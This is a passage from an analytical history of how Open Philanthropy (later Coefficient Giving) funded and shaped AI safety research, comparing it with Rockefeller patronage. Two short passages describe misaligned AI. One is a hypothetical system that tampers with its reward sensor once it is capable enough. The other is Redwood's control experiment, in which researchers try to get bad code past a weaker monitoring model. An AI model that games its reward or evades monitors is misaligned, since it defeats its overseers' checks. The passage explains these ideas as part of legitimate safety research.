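If officers rejected a proposal on one topic that they thought was as good as those they funded on another, they were not just choosing good scientists. How much the refusal mattered depends on whether the applicant then found money elsewhere, dropped the project, or rewrote it to suit the patron. The Swedish result suggests that a patron can influence even the applicants it rejects, so a comparison of funded and rejected applicants should also include scientists who never applied. For the Rockefeller programme, the officers' diaries are likely to be a better source on the reasons for refusals than their letters, since Weaver told officers not to explain a refusal to the applicant.

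**What other money was there?** In the invented example, topic B shrinks only because its unfunded researchers have nowhere else to go. If a second patron had supported all forty of them and the ten unfunded researchers on A, nobody would have left and A's share would have stayed at 50 per cent. By Kohler's account, nutrition research had other backers and could grow without Weaver, whereas biophysics had no university departments to fall back on, so the Foundation's decision not to build it up probably held it back much more. But other money can depend on what the patron has funded. If public agencies later backed biochemistry because Weaver's grants had already produced results there, a historian who counted only the Foundation's share of the spending would underestimate his influence.

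## How does Open Philanthropy decide which AI safety research to fund?

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for supporting AI safety research when it began funding the field, whereas historians could study Weaver's reasons only after the Rockefeller archives opened. Open Philanthropy has published much less about individual grants, so outsiders can rarely tell why one proposal succeeded and another failed.

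### Why it entered the field

In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a request for proposals, a public call in which a funder names the research it wants and invites applications. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, ran the call, and Elon Musk supplied most of the money. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute $1 million around that time.

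In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued for a much larger effort on AI safety. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more (*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He then judged the field by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability.

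Karnofsky argued that AI safety was important because people might misuse AI systems, or a system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he thought the stakes were high enough that even a small probability justified concern. He also considered the field neglected, because Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size.

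His main doubt had been about tractability, because he thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because he now took the 20-year possibility seriously, and partly because researchers had told him about problems they could already study. One of his examples was that a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. The system could pass every test and start tampering only when it became capable enough.

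Karnofsky also wanted more people with technical backgrounds to think about these risks, and he thought a larger field could be valuable even if the first projects achieved nothing. He hoped leading AI researchers would take part, although their profession gave them little incentive. So Open Philanthropy aimed from the start to redirect research, whether or not it succeeded.

### The advisers

Karnofsky worried that promoting lines of research that leading AI researchers did not support would make people take the whole subject less seriously. An expert panel had chosen the grantees in 2015, and he wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had chosen them. In 2016 it was working with several technical advisers, starting with close contacts, to identify the most important problems.

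Open Philanthropy's staff also tried to speak to AI researchers they did not know well, especially sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 when Karnofsky wrote, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But most of the researchers they spoke to had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations are weak evidence that the profession agreed with him. He admitted that his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, might have become an "echo chamber".

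Daniel Dewey, the officer in charge of the programme, came from the same small community. He had worked at the Future of Life Institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and had helped with the 2015 call. In a talk the following year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that the area still took up a lot of senior staff time. He already knew many of the people he might fund, whereas Weaver had come to the Rockefeller Foundation as an outsider to biology.

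Outside researchers later helped to write the calls for proposals. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal 2021) credits Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, two AI researchers who did not work for the funder, as co-authors of one research direction each. This makes it harder to say who stated the agenda first. Some of the topics may have come from researchers, but Open Philanthropy chose which researchers to ask.

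### From idea to payment

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum guide to the field's funders, reports that Open Philanthropy usually finds grants through its own research. That description fits 2025 less well, because a large public call for applications that year contributed to more than 200 technical grants.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes how to apply for a grant. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which staff hoped to answer within two weeks. Staff then asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation. For a small grant, these documents and a short video call would usually be enough, while a larger grant required further discussion of the staff's doubts. Staff aimed to decide within about two months of the application, and applicants had to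 pass legal checks before receiving any money.

One employee is responsible for investigating each grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. The organisation had already changed its approval process for the 2025 call so that staff could move faster.

This gives a single officer a good deal of power, as the organisation intended long before it simplified its approvals. In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that its process deliberately put "major weight" on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. In 2025 the organisation relied on its own grant evaluators, not an outside panel like the one that chose the grantees in 2015. Technical advisers did help to draw up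 the list of topics, so outside researchers formally had more say over the subjects of the 2025 call than over who received the money.

Formally, Open Philanthropy only recommended grants. Good Ventures' record of the awards from the 2021 call, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, describes the amount as what Open Philanthropy "recommended". Good Ventures, as the foundation receiving the recommendation, could presumably decline it. The entry gives no reasons from Good Ventures and no rules for when it might decline, and a list of awards can't show how often it has. The Rockefeller arrangement was clearer in this respect, because the trustees openly debated and cut their officers' programmes.

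Good Ventures' entry names the recipients and groups them by research direction, but gives only a combined total. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first gave this total as $14,459,002 and later as $15,700,072, and Good Ventures has listed $16,604,737 since May 2025. Pages for single grants can be very short. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI alignment projects* (2022) has three sentences explaining a $175,000 grant to a former Open Philanthropy programme officer for a website about AI risk and proposals for safety experiments.

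A historian could use these lists to look up what each recipient had worked on before the award. The lists do not include refused applications, which would show whether a good proposal failed because of its topic.

### Kinds of money

General support pays for an organisation as a whole and lets it decide which studies to carry out. After making such a grant, the patron has less say over particular experiments than Weaver had with his project grants, though it has already chosen whose judgement to trust. The 2025 call offered general support to existing research organisations outside universities, and money to start new ones.

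University researchers could apply for funding for a single project, usually lasting six months to two years, or for a package to set up a new laboratory. Funding a laboratory may affect a field for longer, because a new professor's laboratory keeps training students after the first grant ends.

Open Philanthropy funds fellowships and training programmes to bring people into the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project run by some students connected with a Stanford group. The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). MATS's first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It says that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, although many applicants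 must already have wanted to do that work.

A request for proposals is a way of finding recipients, so it can lead to any of these kinds of grant. The organisation also makes investments. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity would receive some of the proceeds.

### The calls of 2021 and 2025

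| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Research named | Four directions | 21 areas in five groups |
| Money | $16.6 million awarded | About $40 million planned over five months |
| Size of a grant | Up to $1 million over two years | Usually $50,000 to $5 million |
| Uses | Individual projects | Projects, research expenses, new university laboratories, new and existing organisations |
| First application | Project description of two to five pages | 300 words |
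| Ranking of topics | None among the four directions | Eight favoured, three with a high bar |
| Proposals on other topics | Not invited | Accepted, with lower priority |

The 2021 call was for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems that try to do what their designers intended. It covered systems built from large neural networks and had four research directions. The first was measuring and forecasting risks. The second was finding better ways to train systems with human feedback on tasks too difficult or slow for people to judge directly. The third was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a network, and the fourth was making systems truthful and honest.

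These headings were broad. Under interpretability, for example, an applicant could study a few connected parts of a network or look for structure across all of it. But Open Philanthropy required each applicant to explain how the results would help prevent certain failures in training, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI would deprive humanity of control over its future, and it promised to examine these explanations "critically". Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the section on those risks, warned that their views might not represent the whole organisation, but applicants who disagreed with them still had to explain how their work would reduce the risks.

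In August 2021, researchers could comment on a draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for people in the field. Open Philanthropy told them that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that point but was open to other changes. One draft capped grants at $750,000, and the final version raised the cap to $1 million.

Of the 24 successful applicants whom Good Ventures names, 23 were at universities or similar academic institutes, and one was at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risk. Good Ventures lists the other, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, under "Other", so the four directions were not an absolute limit. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months. The grants were not renewable, though the best grantees might be invited to apply for larger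 ones.

The 2025 call covered more subjects and described them in much more detail. Interpretability had been one direction in 2021, but the new call had a group of seven areas on making models more transparent, including probes that monitor a model's internal activity and benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods. In one area, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's internal activity into recognisable features, because it wanted the field to diversify. "Truthful and honest AI" no longer had its own heading.

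A separate, even more detailed guide gave the motivation for each area, the conditions a proposal had to meet, further features the evaluators preferred, and examples of suitable projects. Applicants in 2025 could therefore start from a project the funder had already sketched, rather than having to connect an idea to the funder's worries as applicants did in 2021.

That left less room within each topic, but the 2025 call was more open in other ways: it accepted proposals on subjects outside the list, offered more kinds of support, and welcomed people who had "barely thought about" the topics. The short first application also took little effort, but it did not reduce the greater effort of learning a new subject, which Myers found so hard to offset with money.

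The ranking of topics is the clearest sign that Open Philanthropy did not choose scientists on merit alone. It marked eight areas as favourites and advised applicants who had a choice to avoid three others. One of the three was new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, even though Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that every existing approach might prove insufficient for such systems. Perhaps the evaluators expected many weak proposals there, or found them hard to judge. They admitted that the list was "biased toward" areas they knew, and said it did not rank research by its objective importance.

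### The new name and a larger budget

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and now wanted to advise many donors. It turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. Good Ventures remained the largest source of money, but other donors gave more than $200 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Little of this seems to have gone to AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health.

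The old name partly referred to transparency. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and even the possible drawbacks of new employees, but it found this too difficult to keep up as it grew. Under the new name, each fund shows its own featured grants and the donors who agree to be named, and there is no longer one central database of grants. These changes make the organisation's influence harder to trace.

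In his March 2026 letter, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might put their time into new organisations that could absorb more money later. But the budget grew quickly over the following months. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and it had committed $352 million in August alone. It said it was moving quickly because its staff thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years and wanted organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations.

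Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Officers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) notes that the funder helped Redwood get started.

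Officers now take more initiative too. They encourage grantees to propose bigger budgets and try to create organisations they think are missing. In one case they approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, only 12 days after first speaking to him. He plans an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, so the grant is openly intended to redirect researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for people to found more organisations.

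Berger saw a danger in this, and in his letter he warned against a "strategic funder" who thinks he has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". His remedy was for officers to remain curious and humble, but like Fosdick's appeal to good judgement, this gave grantees no formal power to resist.

### How much of the field's money?

Published totals differ because they cover different things.

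| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | Not given |
| Technical safety, security and field-building together | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| AI safety grants in *AI safety funder bulletin* | Not given | $400 million | $1 billion |

The first two rows come from the funder. For the third, *AI safety funder bulletin* added up the public grants in two of the funder's funds, and that total may include some work that the funder's own category leaves out. The figures count money promised, some of which will take years to reach researchers. For example, Coefficient Giving recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

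The bulletin is also the best available source for Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic money. Its figures for all listed funders total about $550 million for 2025, and Coefficient Giving's $400 million is a little under three-quarters of that. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million lowers the share only to about 70 per cent. For 2026 the bulletin's estimates total roughly $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share drops to about 56 per cent even though its spending more than doubles.

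The estimate for 2026 is much less reliable. The bulletin estimated about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling the amount moved in the first half of the year. It also includes a projected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, though the foundation listed no AI safety grants for 2025. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports a larger pledge, but that money will also pay for health research and work on AI's effects on jobs and children.

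The table counts some money twice, because one listed funder may give to another. It leaves out government programmes and the AI companies' own research, so its percentages are shares of philanthropic funding, not of all spending on AI safety. They also don't show Open Philanthropy's share of technical research, because the bulletin doesn't separate that from policy and training.

The other funders are not all independent of the same donors. Moskovitz is among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in the bulletin's list. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of money depends on AI companies' stock market listings. If the people who get rich from those listings give through Coefficient Giving's funds, Good Ventures could supply a smaller share of the money while the same officers direct more of it.

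## Have its grants changed what AI safety researchers work on?

A funder can supply most of a field's philanthropic money without changing what its researchers work on. Outsiders know too little about Open Philanthropy's grants to measure their effect on the whole field, but they can follow a few cases closely. The best documented is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit. Open Philanthropy gave it about $14.6 million between 2016 and 2020, despite serious doubts about MIRI's research.

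### A programme its patron doubted

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and spent its early years publicising the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and began full-time technical research, and in 2014 it published its first research agenda, known as "agent foundations". A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, and much smaller than that world, but textbook theories of decision-making usually treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player looking at a board. A real system also has to reason about itself, and its parts may pursue conflicting goals. MIRI wanted a mathematical account of how such a system could reason reliably. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, it also wanted to know how a system could learn what people value.

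In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He did not expect the answers to be blueprints for a safe machine.

Logical uncertainty is typical of the problems MIRI chose. In ordinary probability theory, a true statement of arithmetic has a probability of 1, even if nobody has checked it. Yet someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi should presumably give each possible digit a one in ten chance. In 2016 MIRI's researchers proposed a standard for such guesses, called logical induction. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which traders can buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. The prices meet the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.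 The researchers also found a procedure that meets the standard, though it is far too slow to use.

Open Philanthropy reviewed this research in 2016. MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), helped by seven computer science professors and a graduate student, reviewed the four that MIRI had written up. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and judged that all of it together was roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks.

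MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much longer discussions with its staff. That prediction makes the poor reviews harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

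Open Philanthropy's officers considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000 for one year. They wrote that agent foundations seemed less promising than other research they might support, so the topic clearly affected the decision, although they also had doubts about the quality of the work. They gave the smaller grant partly in case their advisers were wrong, and also to keep some variety in the field and recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.

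The officers thought safety research would probably be most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning. In May 2016 MIRI had added a machine learning agenda to its earlier one on agent foundations, and it described the grant as support for both agendas (MIRI 2016). Open Philanthropy wrote that to renew its support after two years, it would probably want a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. A research group that needed the money therefore had good reason to move towards machine learning.

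### MIRI goes its own way

Open Philanthropy gave more in less than two years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the earlier grant. Between the two grants, an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. A committee that advised on support for effective altruist organisations then handled the grant recorded in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and set the amount of the 2020 grant, the largest MIRI had ever received.

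| Year | Grant | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

Open Philanthropy's view of the basic case for and against MIRI had changed little, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The 2020 total included about $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI expected that total and the remainder of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budget for two years.

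By then MIRI had moved further from the research the officers preferred. In 2017 it had started new projects alongside agent foundations. Soares wrote that one theme of these projects was a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. He did not want to concentrate on making current systems more robust, because he thought any advanced system built on similar principles would be too opaque to align. MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private by default, which made its work much harder for outsiders to evaluate, even though Open Philanthropy had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate.

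The ideas also predated Open Philanthropy's first grant. Soares wrote in November 2018 that his colleague Benya Fallenstein had begun the predecessor of this work about three years earlier, and that he had been considering a related approach in 2015. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* attributes the timing to a change in how MIRI's leaders saw the strategic landscape.

Money still affected what MIRI worked on. MIRI had said in 2015 that it might explore several research programmes once it could afford a larger team, and Soares said better finances had let it add the new projects to the old ones. Open Philanthropy had paid for some of that growth, but MIRI had other donors, including people who had made money from cryptocurrency.

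The new projects did not work. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) acknowledged limited progress and quoted Soares as saying that they had "largely failed". MIRI described its funding as good at the time and was not running a winter fundraiser. Over the next two years it cut back its research and reconsidered its strategy. According to MIRI (2025), technical research stopped being its main focus around 2022, when it turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI explained at the end of 2024 that it had not needed to raise money for years because of large donations in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research.

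So MIRI does not seem to have changed course for money on either occasion. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026, but that was about four years after the second change. The gift will help MIRI hire people for work it had already chosen.

Open Philanthropy seems to have influenced MIRI through selection. In 2016 it limited the growth of agent foundations by refusing the larger grant, and by 2020 it was sustaining the same organisation with large grants. Most of this money was general support, which left MIRI's leaders free to decide what to study. MIRI was also unusually hard to influence, because it had held strong views about AI since long before Open Philanthropy existed and had loyal donors who shared them. A young academic who needs a grant to keep a laboratory open may be much easier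 to influence.

### Three academics before and after

Most academic grantees never explained their choices at such length, so the evidence has to come from their publications. Chelsea Finn of Stanford, who received money under the 2021 call, was already known for her work in robotics and meta-learning, which means training a model to learn new tasks from a few examples. In 2016 she and two colleagues at Berkeley published a method for inferring a robot's goal from human demonstrations. In October 2021, around the time the call opened, her group released a method for correcting individual facts in a language model.

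In 2023 she and several Stanford colleagues published direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers without first building a separate model of what they prefer. The method is close to the human feedback direction in the 2021 call, but that doesn't by itself show that Open Philanthropy redirected Finn's work. She had been interested in learning goals from people since at least 2016, and her group was working on language models before any grant arrived. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers all over the world also took up the same problem, most of them without Open Philanthropy's money.

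David Bau of Northeastern University and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, in Israel, have acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support in their papers on interpretability. They had been studying the insides of neural networks for years. In 2017 Bau was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matching individual units in image networks to things people can recognise, such as lamps and trees. The same year Belinkov published a study of what translation networks learn about word forms. In 2022 they worked together on finding and changing facts stored in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

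Bau did change subject when he moved from images to language, but this was the obvious choice in 2022, when language models had become the most capable systems available. Belinkov had worked on language from the start. The grants seem to have supported both men's existing interests more than they created new ones.

These three researchers can only illustrate the problem. They were already well known and probably among those who least needed a funder to suggest a topic. A fair test would add refused applicants and researchers who never applied, as the Swedish study did, and would follow everyone for several years after the grants ended. The 2021 grants lasted up to two years, so a historian could start such a study of them now, but it is too early to do this for the 2025 call.

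### The subjects Good Ventures dropped

A patron's withdrawal can reveal more than its grants, because it shows whether the work carries on without them.

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the work.

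Good Ventures did not publish a list in that statement. Alexander Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, which his staff had wanted to explore. Grantees and other people close to the funder also named wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, and efforts to build the "rationality" community. That community grew up around MIRI and the website LessWrong, tries to improve human reasoning, and has long worried about AI. Only some of these subjects have much to do with AI safety, and they do not include the main lines of technical research.

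In a long public exchange with critics, Moskovitz said that he was limited by attention, energy, stress and political influence as well as money, and that he felt responsible for grants made with his money, even when other people chose them. He thought "reputation" was too narrow a word for these concerns. He also wanted other donors to take over some of the subjects so that they would share the work of defending them.

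Oliver Habryka put more weight on reputation. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong. On the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that Moskovitz's growing concern about his public image, from about mid-2023, had tightly constrained Open Philanthropy. The hosts warned that their episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had already begun to pull back from part of Lightcone's work before the 2024 announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* describes $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else.

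The rule that Lightcone described could have affected more research than the size of the cuts suggests. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes a statement that Good Ventures would not fund a group that did almost any rationality community building, even as a small part of its work. If that is accurate, a group that wanted a grant for AI safety had a reason to give up an unrelated activity, or never to start one. Such redirection would leave little trace, because no grant officer would need to refuse anything. Habryka told Moskovitz that his decisions had also made Open Philanthropy's own staff more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that they probably had, said he had not intended this, and promised to try to reduce the effect.

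Both men had a stake in how people understood the episode, and neither could say how many researchers had avoided a topic. A few grantees' explanations of why they dropped a project would be more useful than either man's general impression.

#### Who replaced the money?

Other donors replaced some of the lost funding. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that the Navigation Fund had promised to sustain the group's work on insect welfare through 2026, but that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The contributor guessed that the group had also lost significant money for research on digital minds. It had raised only some short-term funding to replace that money.

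The argument over politics was more heated. Some people in that discussion said that Open Philanthropy had become very reluctant to fund anything right of centre, and others flatly denied it. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had told the staff it was not the right donor for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but that the staff regularly recommended such work to other donors. He thought the main limit was a lack of promising projects, since "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available.

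One critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that few people would found organisations in areas that Good Ventures would not fund. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, especially for his own team, and the critic conceded that the share might be much lower in AI governance. The critic still had a point about founders, because those who expect a subject not to be funded won't apply, and a grant officer will then see a shortage of applicants and conclude that money is not the problem.

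By October 2025 Good Ventures had relaxed some of the restrictions and was again willing to consider recommendations on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and some research on humanity's long-term strategy. The withdrawal had lasted a little over a year for some subjects. A small organisation could run out of money in that time, although it is short for a piece of academic research.

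The episode is better evidence of the donors' power than of its effect on science. The donors could rule out funding for a subject that their own officers wanted to explore, much as Rockefeller's trustees had ended Weaver's earth science programme. But the subjects closest to AI safety were small and new, and researchers had little time to leave them before the donors changed their minds.

### Where the main research lines began

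Researchers in universities and companies had started working on human feedback and interpretability before Open Philanthropy made them two of the four research directions in its 2021 call. Both are now large fields, but that doesn't by itself show that Open Philanthropy set the agenda of AI safety.

The idea of training a machine by having people judge its behaviour dates from well before the current concern with AI safety. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, described a system that learned from rewards a person gave it as it acted. In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the version that later became influential.

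In their method a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. The system then fits a reward function, a rule that gives each clip a score, to many such choices. If the clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the chance that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The chance that a person prefers the first clip is one half when the two scores are equal, and it rises as the first clip's score increases relative to the second's. A second learning process then trains the system to behave in ways that score highly. A simulated robot learned from about 900 human choices to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify directly. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and used it in training ChatGPT.

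OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a $30 million grant to it in March 2017, so this was not purely company research. But the grant can hardly have prompted the paper, which came out only three months later. Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote it, were also among the advisers who had reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2016. When Open Philanthropy's officers named human feedback as a research direction in 2021, they were promoting an approach that people they already consulted had developed.

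Interpretability has a similar history. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University published pictures of what the layers of an image network respond to. Olah, another of the 2016 advisers, helped produce a better-known set at Google in 2015. He continued the work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Much of the most influential interpretability research has come from company employees whose salaries did not depend on a grant.

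Grants played a larger part in later developments. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tool mentioned in the 2025 call, worked on language models. Cunningham was affiliated with MATS, which Open Philanthropy had supported from its early days. Anthropic published similar results a few weeks later, so the technique would evidently have emerged without Cunningham's paper, but grants had helped people outside AI companies develop it at about the same time.

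AI control, which Redwood Research introduced in December 2023, is the best candidate for a line of work begun with Open Philanthropy's money. Control researchers assume that alignment may have failed and look for ways to use a system safely even if it is trying to deceive them. In Redwood's first experiment, a powerful model solved programming problems, a weaker but more trusted model checked the answers for hidden flaws, and people could inspect only a few answers. The researchers then played the part of a hostile model and tried to get bad code past the checks. By 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute was also working on control.

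Open Philanthropy had helped Redwood get started, and without that help there might have been no organisation to develop the idea of AI control. But Redwood had begun with other subjects, including interpretability and training models to be reliable in rare, dangerous situations, and its researchers moved to AI control after they had the money. As with MIRI, Open Philanthropy had chosen researchers who then chose their own topic. That is still a considerable influence, because a different funder might have chosen people who would never have thought of AI control.

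Abir-Am's warning about undeserved credit applies here too. Geoffrey Irving had been working on alignment for years before Coefficient Giving granted his organisation $160 million. In 2018, at OpenAI, he, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The grant therefore can't be credited with Irving's ideas, though it is large enough that it may change how many people work on them.

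### Could researchers have found the money elsewhere?

Open Philanthropy's influence should be weakest where other funders are willing to pay. AI companies fund research on human feedback and interpretability for commercial reasons as well as safety, so both would probably have continued without philanthropic funding. Independent organisations have fewer alternatives. Redwood could not have set up a control team inside a company without giving up some of its independence, and few other donors in 2021 could have supported a group of its size.

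By 2025 there were more funders. The AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research that July, with contributions from partners including the Canadian government, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. Groups outside the universities can also raise money from several sources, as MIRI did. Its 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, added $1.6 million, and an anonymous donor later gave $2.9 million. These three sums together were still less than Moskovitz's $10 million.

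These sources are not always independent of Open Philanthropy's judgement. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* asks for $3.9 million and says that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving had evaluated it and were recommending it to other donors. Good Ventures may pay nothing for that research, but the same officers still help decide whether it happens.

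## Does a shared outlook shape the field without instructions?

Kay thought a patron could influence a science without giving orders if its officers and the scientists already shared an outlook. Sinsheimer objected that scientists do not think that way. The Rockefeller Foundation left research in biology to the scientists it paid, but Open Philanthropy also employed people to study the subject it funded, and they published long reports on when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Because they wrote down their outlook, often with probabilities, it is easier to check whether researchers adopted it than in the Rockefeller case.

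### Three reports on AI risk

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* that her forecast mattered outside the organisation because Open Philanthropy controlled so much of the field's money.

Cotra assumed that someone would build transformative AI once they could afford enough computing to train it. She estimated that amount by weighting six comparisons with biology, known as anchors.

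| Anchor | What it is based on | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network on the scale of the brain, learning from quick feedback | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as much information as the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
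| Medium-horizon network | The same brain-scale network, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network, with very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

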